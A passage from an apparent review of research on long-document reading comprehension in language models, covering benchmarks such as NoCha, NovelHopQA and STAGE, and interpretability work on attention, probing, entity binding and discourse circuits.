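For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a reader needs to judge the claims. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models judged correctly. The last column shows results for GPT-4o when it received only the 50 excerpts that a search program ranked highest by word overlap with the claim, which make up about 17% of a book on average.

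| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs (%) | Closed models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| One continuous passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 47.9 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

Accuracy falls when the evidence spans more of the book, as we would expect if models rely mostly on local evidence. But only 15 pairs depended on one or two sentences, so the size of the 18-point gap is uncertain. Even these pairs were much harder than finding a "needle", a sentence planted in unrelated text. GPT-4-Turbo found every needle in a standard 128,000-token test but judged 40.2% of the NoCha pairs correctly. Unlike a needle, a sentence in a novel is surrounded by others about the same people and events.

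Background knowledge helped somewhat, even though the books were new. The closed models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, where the author invents much of the world. The speculative novels were also longer, but the models did better on historical fiction than on the shorter contemporary novels.

The models sometimes judged a claim correctly but gave wrong reasons. Three team members checked the models' explanations for books they had read. Among correctly judged claims, 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's contained errors.

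These scores are now out of date. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha, which consists of out-of-copyright classics because Karpinska and colleagues kept the claims about new novels private. The models' training data probably included the classics many times, along with summaries and criticism, so success on them is much weaker evidence of reading than success on the new books would be.

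### Long texts and hard questions

A model may do badly on a novel because any long input makes it less accurate, because it can't find the relevant passages, or because it finds them and draws the wrong conclusion. Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking the same question with different amounts of text.

Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about stories from four collections. They gave the models either the story that a claim was about or the whole collection, which was about six times as long. The claims and the evidence stayed the same. Claude 3 Opus judged up to 44.5 percentage points fewer pairs of claims correctly with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy fell only a little. This suggests that irrelevant text was a large part of the problem for some models.

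Epoch AI, a research group, describes a similar design in Fiction.liveBench, which uses stories from a website for amateur writers. Its makers wrote shortened versions of 30 stories that kept the details needed to answer the questions. The questions require readers to work out what characters know and the order of events. If a model can answer from a short version but not from the full story, its difficulty is with length or with finding the evidence. With only 36 questions, one answer changes a score by almost three percentage points.

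*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a larger scale, with 4,000 questions about 83 novels from Project Gutenberg. GPT-4o wrote a question about one paragraph. It then received another paragraph from the same part of the book that shared keywords with the first, and rewrote the question so that a reader would need both. Repeating this produced questions that depend on up to four paragraphs. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models in percent, except in the first row, which gives the range.

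| Text supplied | Questions on one paragraph | Questions on four paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–7 | 1–2 |
| Only the paragraphs needed | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens of the novel | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| 128,000 tokens of the novel | 81.7 | 68.9 |
| Seven extracts chosen by a search program | 54.7 | 43.8 |

The first row rules out prior knowledge as the source of most correct answers, even though the novels are old and easy to find online. The second row rules out an inability to draw inferences as the main cause of the errors in long texts, since the models could nearly always combine the four paragraphs when they saw nothing else. The remaining explanations are the length of the input and the difficulty of finding the evidence. The experiment can't separate them, because adding more of the novel increases both.

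The models were better than the search program at finding the paragraphs. They answered 68.9% of the four-paragraph questions when they read through 128,000 tokens themselves, but 43.8% when they were given seven extracts chosen by the program. So a model that reads a large part of a novel gets information from it that a search for similar wording misses.

They also did better than one would expect if they looked for each paragraph separately. At 128,000 tokens, they kept 87% of the accuracy they had with only the right paragraph. If they had an independent 87% chance of finding each of four paragraphs, they would keep 0.87⁴, about 57%, of their accuracy on the longest chains. In fact they kept 74%. Finding one paragraph may have led them to the others, or they may have answered some questions without all four.

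One of the paper's example questions describes a telescope whose mirror cracked, power surged, control panel flickered and temperature rose, then asks which four malfunctions the team recorded. The model left out the overheating coil. Answering requires a reader to collect four details, most of which the question already gives away, but to infer little from them. High scores on the isolated paragraphs may therefore mean only that the inferences were easy.

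Gupta and colleagues' account of their data is also inconsistent. They say they discarded every question that any model missed when it had only the right paragraphs. They list 42 of the 1,000 four-paragraph questions as discarded, but the weakest model missed about 104. This doesn't affect the large drop from short to long texts, but it makes small differences in the table less trustworthy.

### Knowing the book already

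New novels stop being new to models once companies train on later text. Yu and colleagues wanted a task that would last longer, so they had two language models invent prequels, short accounts of what a character did before the book begins. The task is to judge whether each prequel is consistent with the book. Nobody had written about these prequels before, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers.

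Four annotators labelled 795 prequels about characters from 13 books. In one prequel, the Abbé Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an Indian medical text and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators judged that this contradicts the novel, partly because Faria never shows any such expertise. No single sentence proves that he never shows it, so a reader has to know everything he does in the book.

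Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the prequels require evidence from several parts of the story. This figure appears to include all 434 consistent prequels, since it matches the share left after removing the 94 that a single detail contradicts. A reader can only be sure that nothing contradicts a prequel by considering the whole book, but could also call it consistent simply because it sounds plausible. Among the 361 prequels that contradict their books, 74% conflict with more than one isolated detail.

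The table shows the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, "consistent" and "contradict". People scored 81.7 on a subset of the prequels.

| Model | No book text | 40 retrieved extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 61.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result without being given any of the book's text. It was relying on its stored knowledge of the plot, and it did worse when given extracts. The new prequels therefore prevent a model from repeating a stored answer, but not from using stored knowledge of the book.

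The same result shows that length can't be the only obstacle, because all five models did much worse than people even though none was given a book to read. They may have remembered the books imperfectly or reasoned badly from what they remembered. Yu and colleagues favour bad reasoning as the explanation, and they found that models often reached the right answer with flawed reasoning. But the scores don't show how well these models would have done after reading a complete book.

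*STAGE* (2026), a test based on films, shows more clearly how much models rely on prior knowledge. It uses 151 complete English and Chinese screenplays, averaging about 30,000 words. Many of the films are famous, so its developers also made a version of each screenplay with the names replaced. Replacing the names had a small and uncertain effect on scores, but removing the screenplay text lowered accuracy by 42 to 52 percentage points. Models might still recognise a famous plot under different names, but they evidently needed the text for most of their correct answers.

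### When the right scenes are in front of the model

Of these tests, STAGE covers the most recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 5,010 reading questions require evidence from several scenes, often about how a character's aims, knowledge or relationships have changed. The bakery passage shows why such changes are difficult. Its last sentence names Dana Cole as the buyer of the shop, but the right answer to "Who owned the shop in 2010?" is Marta Ruiz. A reader has to know both owners and when each owned the shop.

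In the main comparison, the models received only the scenes that a search program chose from the screenplay. With the best of five search methods, the three models answered between 61.2% and 62.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-235B, an older open-weight model, scored 60.8%. Such similar scores from different models suggest that much depended on which scenes the search program supplied.

The developers therefore looked separately at cases where the supplied scenes included all the marked evidence. Accuracy was 24 to 27 points higher in these cases, so failed retrieval caused many of the errors. But 27.1% to 29.6% of the answers were still wrong. On questions about time, only 44.9% to 48.9% were right.

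These remaining errors are the best evidence in this group of tests that models fail to make inferences. Neither failed retrieval nor the length of a whole screenplay can account for them, and a lack of prior knowledge shouldn't matter when the evidence is in the text. Grading errors probably explain a small part, since another language model marked the answers and agreed with human graders on 93% of a sample. In NovelHopQA, by contrast, models answered 93% of four-paragraph questions correctly once they had the right paragraphs. This is probably because its questions are easier: they require collecting four details, not working out which of several facts was true at a given moment.

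A second STAGE task measures whether a model can keep a description of a character up to date. After each part of the screenplay, the model revises its description of what the character wants, knows and has promised. In one version of the task, it starts each revision from a correct description. In the other, it starts from its own previous description, so omissions can build up.

| Model | New developments covered, correct description (%) | New developments covered, own description (%) | New developments contradicted, own description (%) |
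|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 70.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 57.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.4 |

The last column gives the share of the model's statements about new developments that conflict with the screenplay. The strong models left out developments far more often than they got them wrong. Their coverage fell only a little when they relied on their own earlier descriptions, whereas Qwen3-8B's fell by more than a quarter.

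This task comes close to testing for what Kintsch called a situation model. GPT-5.5's descriptions were mostly accurate but incomplete, as a person's memory of a film might be. STAGE reports no human score for this task, so it is hard to tell how far 76.5% is from ordinary comprehension.

### How one sentence leads to the next

A reader also has to recognise what a sentence does in a text, for example whether it explains the previous one, gives an exception to it or describes what happened next. Questions about characters and events test this only indirectly.

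*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. In one task, the models saw a report with one sentence removed and had to choose the missing sentence from several candidates on the same subject. They averaged 73.1% on ordinary short-answer questions based on one paragraph and 72.6% on those based on two, but chose the right missing sentence only 21.1% of the time.

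Length alone can't explain such a large difference. The reports in the missing-sentence task averaged about 31,000 tokens, only slightly more than the 29,000 in the two-paragraph task. The models also didn't have to search for the candidates, which were printed with the instructions.

Li and colleagues concluded that models choose sentences by surface cues, such as connecting words like "however" and repeated names or years, rather than by their role in the paragraph. This would be another form of local matching. In their main example, a report opens with the dates of a UN working group's first session. In the correct next sentence, the group adopts its report on Algeria at its 15th meeting. Models often chose a sentence that gives the date of the 11th meeting, when the group reviewed Algeria, and repeats the year and other details.

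This example is unclear because the group had to review Algeria before it could adopt a report on the review, so a careful human reader might choose the same sentence as the models. Li and colleagues based their conclusion partly on error explanations that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and people checked. A stronger test would be to remove the connecting words or change the repeated names and see whether the models' choices change.

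The 21.1% also reflects other kinds of failure. Models sometimes left a gap unfilled, most often near the start of a report, far from the instructions. When Li and colleagues moved the instructions, accuracy improved in the text near their new position. Accuracy also depended on the order of the candidates. It was 24% when the most misleading ones came last and 16% when they came first, although the text and the choices were the same. So at least some of the errors came from the way the models handled a long multiple-choice test.

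Short passages avoid most of these complications. *BeDiscovER* includes a task in which a model is given two pieces of text in context and must classify the relation between them as one of 17 types, such as contrast or cause. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini scored between 36 and 57, depending on which of six theories of discourse the annotators had followed. The best system trained for the task scored between 65 and 83, despite having fewer than four billion parameters.

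Text length and failed retrieval can't explain the low scores, because the two pieces of text are already marked. The scores could be low because the model fails to make the inference or because the labels are unfamiliar. In the bakery passage, the oven fails and then Ruiz sells the shop. One annotator might call this a cause and another a sequence of events, and a trained system can learn which label a group of annotators prefers. A model that can't name the relation in the annotators' terms may still understand the text. GPT-5-mini did worst on one of the newest theories, which probably appeared rarely in its training data.

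In another BeDiscovER task, the model reads a news report and decides how two events relate in time. This task is easier to interpret because "before" and "after" mean the same to everyone. The researchers then removed everything except the sentences that mention the two events. This raised scores by two to three points when the events were in the same or neighbouring sentences, but lowered them by two to nine points when the events were far apart. The models had evidently been using the text between distant events to put them in order, which a system that matches single sentences wouldn't do.

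They still did it poorly. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 36.7 on the distant events, compared with 57.9 for a version of Llama 3.3 trained on the task. Arithmetic was not the problem, since GPT-5-mini correctly answered 88.2% of questions about calculating dates and durations. It had similar trouble putting shuffled sentences back in order when the texts were long, restoring the exact order of 76% of one set of very short stories but 23% of a set of film plots.

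### The gap between local and global questions

Three of these tests compare questions that require only a small part of a text with questions that require more of it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test and models | Narrower evidence | Wider evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha, closed models of 2024 | 59.8 (one or two sentences) | 41.6 (whole book) | 18.2 |
| NovelHopQA at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 75.3 (one paragraph) | 57.4 (four paragraphs) | 17.9 |
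| NovelHopQA at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 (one paragraph) | 78.6 (four paragraphs) | 10.6 |
| MGAL, average of 12 models | 73.1 (one paragraph) | 72.6 (two paragraphs) | 0.5 |

The tests differ too much for the rows to show a trend over time, and four paragraphs are much shorter than a whole book. But the two Gemini models answered the same questions, and the gap was much smaller for the stronger one. In MGAL, needing a second paragraph made almost no difference.

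For short texts, the gap between one-paragraph and four-paragraph questions has practically closed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the paragraphs it needed, it answered 96.8% of the one-paragraph questions and 96.2% of the four-paragraph ones. With 64,000 tokens of the novel, the gap was 9.9 points, and it was nearly the same with 128,000. So part of the gap remains in longer texts, but it doesn't grow in proportion to their length, at least within this range. Banerjee and colleagues' results on much longer texts also suggest this, since the best models of 2026 could connect two sentences hidden among a million characters.

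In STAGE, models wrongly answered more than half of the questions about what was true at a particular point in a story, even when they had all the scenes they needed. Better search or longer inputs would therefore not be enough to correct those errors. The STAGE scores probably understate what the best systems can now do, because companies had released stronger models than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the autumn of 2026.

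## What the networks' internal states encode

Researchers with access to a network's internals can study how it reaches its answers more directly than from the answers alone. They measure what information its hidden states contain, or change those states and see whether the answer changes.

### How the 2016 reader picks a name

The network that Chen and colleagues built compares the hidden state pᵢ of each word with the question vector q. The softmax function turns these comparisons into attention weights that add up to one, and the network uses them to average the hidden states:

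αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qᵀWpᵢ), o = Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ

The comparison is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in q and linear in pᵢ. Because the network learns the matrix W, a direction in the question vector can match a different direction in the hidden state, which a plain dot product would not allow. The answer is the marker a in the article with the largest value of

e(a)ᵀo

where e(a) is a vector that the network has learned for that marker.

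In the last step, the network has to recover one name from o, a single average over an article of nearly 800 words, and it is not obvious why this works. The marker vectors can't describe anyone, because a marker stands for someone different in each article. The earlier network by Hermann and colleagues used an extra layer to combine o with the question again before answering. Chen and colleagues removed that layer without losing accuracy. They believed the network only had to learn to return the entity that received the most attention.

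### A property and a pointer

In *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016) suggested that each hidden state has two parts, a property that the text states at that point and a pointer to the entity that has the property. In logic, this is a predicate applied to a constant, written Φ(c). In their account, a question asks for an x with some property Ψ, and the network looks for an entity c whose stated property Φ implies Ψ.

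The final score of a marker is a weighted sum over the article:

e(a)ᵀo = Σᵢ αᵢ e(a)ᵀpᵢ

Suppose that pᵢ = sᵢ + cᵢ, where sᵢ is the property and cᵢ the pointer, and that the properties and the pointers occupy two perpendicular sets of directions. If the marker vectors e(a) lie among the pointers, then e(a)ᵀsᵢ = 0, and the properties drop out of the score. Suppose also that e(a)ᵀcᵢ equals some constant k wherever the article mentions a, and 0 everywhere else. Then

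e(a)ᵀo = k Σ αᵢ, summed over the mentions of a

If Wang and colleagues are right, Chen's network learned from examples to add up the attention on each entity's mentions and pick the entity with the highest total. Kadlec and colleagues had already built this rule into their Attention Sum Reader.

They checked the prediction by training Chen's network on the CNN questions and measuring e(a)ᵀpᵢ. In the development articles, the value averaged 10.66 at about 222,000 entity mentions and −0.57 across the 93 million combinations of an entity and a place that doesn't mention it. Both sets of values had a standard deviation of 1.5 or less, so they hardly overlapped. One word before or after a mention, the average fell to 2.32.

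A small example shows how the parts work together. Take two people from the bakery passage, Ruiz, who opened the business, and Paul, who kept the books. Let the first two numbers in each vector stand for the properties "founded it" and "did its accounts", and the last two for pointers to Ruiz and Paul:

p(Ruiz) = (2, 0, 1, 0), p(Paul) = (0, 2, 0, 1)

The question is "X looked after the firm's accounts", so q = (0, 1, 0, 0). To keep the example simple, let W change nothing. The match with the question is 0 for Ruiz and 2 for Paul. The softmax function turns these into weights of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 and e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88. The weighted average is

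o = 0.12 × (2, 0, 1, 0) + 0.88 × (0, 2, 0, 1) = (0.24, 1.76, 0.12, 0.88)

With the marker vectors e(Ruiz) = (0, 0, 1, 0) and e(Paul) = (0, 0, 0, 1), Ruiz scores 0.12 and Paul 0.88, so the network answers Paul.

Here the network extracts a relation by matching paraphrases. The question and the passage share no important words, but training has given "looked after the accounts" and "kept the books" vectors that point in nearly the same direction. This is consistent with the results on the hand-sorted CNN questions, where the network's largest lead over the classifier was in paraphrasing.

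Because the formula adds up weak matches, it can also favor a name that is mentioned often over one that matches the question better. Suppose the article mentions Ruiz three more times, each time with a property that matches the question half as well as Paul's does. Her total weight is then proportional to 1 + 3e, or 9.2, against e², or 7.4, for Paul, and the network answers Ruiz. This may explain the error in Kadlec and colleagues' example, where the wrong name occurred more often with the word "film". Adding up matches also doesn't combine two facts to infer a third.

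Wang and colleagues also suggested how a vector could express implication. If each property is a list of ones and zeros, Φ implies Ψ when ΦᵀΨ is at least as large as the number of ones in Ψ. "Kept the bakery's books and paid its staff" implies "kept the bakery's books", but not the other way round. But the trained network has no such threshold. Its softmax function only compares the available candidates, so the network picks the best match even if it doesn't imply what the question asks. It can therefore choose a sentence about NBC and Central Park over the right sentence about ABC.

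The evidence is stronger for the pointer than for the property. At a mention of ent193, the input word is ent193 itself, so it isn't surprising that the hidden state there identifies it. For the property, Wang and colleagues showed that question vectors point in a somewhat similar direction to the hidden states at mentions (an average cosine of 0.22) and are almost perpendicular to the marker vectors (−0.03). But this check leaves out W, which the network uses to compare questions with hidden states.

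They also didn't measure how far away the words that make up a property can be. The recurrent networks could in principle carry "in the shop that Cole bought" from the last sentence of the bakery passage back to the word "Leeds". The matching step would then find the city, but the networks would already have joined the sentences in their hidden states.

### When nobody marks the names

Wang and colleagues measured how much the markers help a network using Who-did-What, which leaves the names visible. They tried replacing the names with markers, and they also tried a "one-hot pointer reader", which keeps the names but adds five numbers to each word's vector to show which candidate, if any, the word refers to. Each question has at most five candidates.

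| System | Who-did-What test (%) |
|---|---|
| Chen's network, names visible | 45.8 |
| Attention Sum Reader, names visible | 58.8 |
| Chen's network, names replaced with markers | 64.5 |
| One-hot pointer reader, names visible | 64.4 |
| People | 84 |

Marking the candidates raised accuracy by almost 19 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that networks like Chen's had not learned to work out who a name refers to and needed software for that step.

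The missing skill may be simpler than working out pronouns. String matching marked most of the names, and name-recognition software added only about two points. The network may have failed to learn a useful vector for every name, since some names in the test were never candidates in training. Markers remove that problem, and so does the pointer reader, which has only five possible outputs. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network failed to resolve references or saw too few examples of each name.

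Onishi, one of the team, later applied the same idea to a transformer. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (Onishi, 2020) reports that this transformer did better than other networks of similar size on the development questions of WikiHop, a multi-hop test.

### Paraphrase and sentence structure in later models

Large language models have no special marker vectors, so researchers need other ways to study what their hidden states have in common. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B. They averaged each model's hidden states over a sentence to get one vector per sentence, then calculated the distance between every two sentences. Two models are aligned if they agree on which sentences are close together and which are far apart. The measure is

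alignment(A, B) = ρ(Dᴬ, Dᴮ)

where Dᴬ and Dᴮ are the two models' lists of distances and ρ is the correlation between their rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The average alignment between the two models was 0.47 for 750 sentences. It was 0.44 when one model received paraphrases instead, 0.22 when one received the same words in random order, and 0.21 with only the content words in random order.

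So a sentence's vector depends more on the sentence's meaning than on which words it uses, which is necessary for recognising a paraphrase. This effect develops across the network's layers. In the first layer, scrambled sentences were aligned almost as well as the originals and better than the paraphrases. In deeper layers, the paraphrases moved closer to the originals and the scrambled sentences moved away.

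The vectors don't appear to capture exactly who did what. In another comparison, Wu and Khosla changed the meaning but kept most of the words. Alignment barely changed when "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president", or when they reversed the order of two sentences in a short story. But it fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when they changed the logic, for instance from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle".

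Scrambling the words of a sentence lowers the alignment score a lot, but swapping its subject and object barely changes it. Much of the drop may occur because scrambled sentences are ungrammatical, unlike most of the text the models trained on. The method is also coarse. In samples of web text, alignment was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" are both far from a sentence about a bicycle, and averaging over all the words further blurs the difference between them. A model can therefore store that difference and still get the same alignment score.

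Some of the alignment between the two models doesn't depend on meaning. It was still 0.31 when both models received lists of invented words. The scores are most useful for comparing versions of the same sentences, and are weak evidence of how much two models understand.

### Keeping track of who has what

To follow a longer text, a model has to update what it has stored about each person and thing. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BART and T5, two transformers from 2019 and 2020, do this. In their example, a chest contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't say so.

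Li and colleagues used a method called probing, in which they trained a simple classifier, the probe, to read facts out of the language model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. The probe receives the averaged hidden states for a mention of the chest and a vector for a statement such as "the chest is empty", and classifies the statement as true, false or unknown. If a simple classifier can do this for new texts, the hidden states must contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

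They used two kinds of text. Alchemy describes the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld produces transcripts of simple text games. The table gives the percentage of entities, and of whole situations, for which the probe got every fact right.

| Hidden states from | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole situation | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole situation |
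|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| None: assume nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

In Alchemy, the probe used only the hidden states for a beaker's opening description, but it could often identify the beaker's contents after several instructions. Those hidden states therefore contained information from later sentences, which is possible because the encoders in BART and T5 process text in both directions. This goes beyond matching a question with one sentence, because a beaker's final contents may not be stated in any sentence.

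The result is modest, though. In Alchemy, the probe beat the assumption that nothing changes by only about 12 points, and it rarely got a whole situation right. Li and colleagues had also trained the models further on each kind of text. Without that training, T5's score for entities hardly fell in either setting, but its score for whole situations in Alchemy fell to 4.3%.

Researchers also edited the hidden states directly, and the text the models then wrote changed in predictable ways. This matters because a probe alone shows only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

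Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used such changes to study a narrower question. Suppose that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model that stores "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" still needs to know which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, or binding ID, to each:

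hidden state of a person = vector for the person + person tag k

hidden state of a country = vector for the country + country tag k

Alice and France both have the tag for pair 0, and Bob and Thailand both have the tag for pair 1. To determine where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If the proposal is right, exchanging the tags of France and Thailand and leaving everything else alone should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's hidden state and subtracted it from the other's. In a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, accuracy on the original pairs fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they also exchanged the people's tags, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned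 to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

They found these tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, and tags from one task also worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, the models linked the pairs differently. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the hidden state records the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this part affects which attribute the model recalls.

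Binding is necessary for understanding a document, since a model that confuses the characters can't follow a story. But each pair in these texts appears in a single sentence, so a single-sentence relation extractor would need binding too. The experiments show how a model keeps facts apart, but they don't show how it combines them. Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model has more trouble telling two tags apart when they are close together. That could become a problem in a novel with dozens of characters, but the main experiments used only two pairs.

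### Finding the right paragraph

In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one word to another. Each head weights the words in the text and passes on a weighted mixture of their vectors. Some heads, which researchers call retrieval heads, pick out relevant words from far back in a text and copy them.

*AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026) examined whole layers of attention heads in three small language models as they processed questions from MuSiQue. It scored each paragraph by the strongest attention from any word of the question to any word of the paragraph, averaged over the heads in a layer. It then checked how highly each layer ranked the paragraphs that the question was written to require.

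Only some layers, most of them in the second half of the network, ranked the paragraphs needed to answer the question highly. Earlier layers favoured the paragraph for the first step of the question, and later layers favoured those for the steps that depend on it. For example, to find the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, a reader first needs the date of the fire, 1871. The order of the layers fits a model that finds the date first and then uses it. Attention alone doesn't prove this, because Fu and colleagues did not change the first fact to see whether the later layers would favour a different paragraph.

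In a second experiment, they hid a sentence in documents of about 100,000 tokens and counted the attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B that attended to it more than to anything else. The number did not fall when the sentence was in the middle of the document. Language models often do worse when evidence is in the middle of a long text, so a model's heads may attend to a sentence that the model fails to use in its answer.

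### Circuits for "so" and "but"

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a network that does a particular job. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) looked for circuits that handle the relation between two parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. In their example, the model must choose between two continuations of "Bob is hungry". The right one is "he goes to the canteen" after "so" and "the canteen is closed" after "but".

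To measure how important a connection is, they run the model on the "but" version and replace what passes along that connection with what passed along it in the "so" version. If the model moves towards "he goes to the canteen", the connection carries information about the relation. For a connection e and a measure L of the model's preference, the effect is

g(e) = L("but" version, with e taken from the "so" version) − L("but" version)

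Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated g(e) from the gradient of L, which was about a thousand times faster.

In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, about 200 connections (roughly 0.2% of the total) were enough to restore around 90% of the full model's preference for the right answer. The same number of random connections restored almost none of it. A circuit for a simpler task, predicting that Mary gives a beer to John in a sentence about the two of them, restored about 50%, so part of the original task needs only general word prediction.

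Circuits for different relations shared 80 to 120 of their 200 most important connections. Miao and Kan also found separate circuits for five linguistic features. The relation circuits overlapped most with those for modality, which covers words such as "might" and "must", and least with those for coreference. In the lower layers, every connection in the relation circuits also served one of the linguistic features, and connections that served only the relations appeared higher up.

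The experiment is narrower than its subject suggests, because the two versions differ in a single connecting word and replacing activations can only reveal parts of the network that respond to that difference. The circuits therefore show how GPT-2 uses "so" and "but" when they appear. The bakery passage has no such word, so a reader has to infer that the broken oven led to the sale. The texts are also only two clauses long, and Miao and Kan had to train the model on the task first, after which it was right about 80% of the time.

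### Parts that respond to stories

Stories are closer to whole texts than pairs of clauses are. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three models for parts that are more active when a text is more like a story. They rated short passages from 1 to 5 on agency (whether characters act and experience things), event sequencing and world building, and averaged the three ratings to measure each passage's narrativity.

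Liu and colleagues looked at attention heads, single neurons and features. To get features, researchers train a second network to split each hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The team then switched off the parts whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity.

Switching off the selected features made the models worse at predicting the next word, and the damage was greater in more story-like passages. The correlation between damage and narrativity was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with almost none when an equal number of random features were switched off. Switching off neurons had a similar effect, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.84, but switching off attention heads had little effect.

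Switching off the agency features also changed the models' own writing. The agency rating of Llama 3.1 8B's texts fell by 1.53 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.06 when random features were switched off. In one case, Llama without its agency features was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle and wrote repair instructions instead. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of stories without knowing which version of the model had written each one. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the text from the model with random features switched off to be more story-like.

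The three dimensions were not separate inside the models. Switching off the agency features lowered stories' event-sequencing ratings more than switching off the event features did (by 2.02 points versus 1.59 in Llama). Switching off the world-building features had no selective effect on world building.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models need these features to understand stories. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from switching off these features, minus the change from switching off an equal number of random features.

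| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a story, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Choosing the ending of a story, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Choosing the ending of a story, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Choosing the ending of a story, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA: causes and effects in personal stories | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA: elementary science | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
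| FaithDial: preferring replies that fit the source | −2.0 | −0.7 |

In English, scores fell more on the story tests than on the science test, which is consistent with the features helping the models follow stories. But the drop on CosmosQA, the test closest to reading comprehension, was small. In Llama, the features made no clear difference on stories in other languages. A general understanding of plot should also help in Russian, so Llama's features may partly encode how English stories are written.

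The features' labels also suggest that recognising a text as a story may require much less than keeping track of what happens in it. Software had earlier generated each label from the text that activates the feature, and many of the labels refer to grammar or punctuation. One of the features most strongly correlated with narrativity in Gemma (0.86) is labelled "punctuation and sentence endings".

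### Where people look and where networks attend

Another way to study attention is to compare it with human eye movements. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 800 questions from the RACE school exams and had 25 people answer each one. Participants saw the question before the passage and earned more for answering quickly, while a camera recorded how long they looked at each word.

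The questions were local (about a fact, a cause or an inference from a detail) or global (about the theme, the purpose or the best title). Zou and colleagues predicted the reading times from each network's attention weights, and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual times.

| Predictor | Correlation with reading times | Accuracy on the questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question's words | about 0.2 | 26–27 |
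| Chen's 2016 network | about 0.1 | 47.6 |
| Transformers before training on the questions | about 0.5 | 37.1 |
| Transformers after training on the questions | higher for local questions only | 73.0 |

People answered 77.9% of the questions correctly. Chen's network answered far more questions correctly than the word-matching programs did, but its attention resembled human reading less. It may not have answered the way people do, but the comparison is also uneven. Chen's network has one attention weight per word, while the transformers have 144, so a statistical prediction from the transformers is based on many more numbers.

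Much of the transformers' success comes from ordinary properties of text. People spend longer on long and rare words whatever the question is, and the transformers' correlation was already about 0.5 before they learned to answer questions. When Zou and colleagues removed the influence of word length, word frequency, predictability and position on the screen, the correlation fell to about 0.3. It fell to about 0.2 when they also removed the influence of each word's relevance to the question, as judged by other people.

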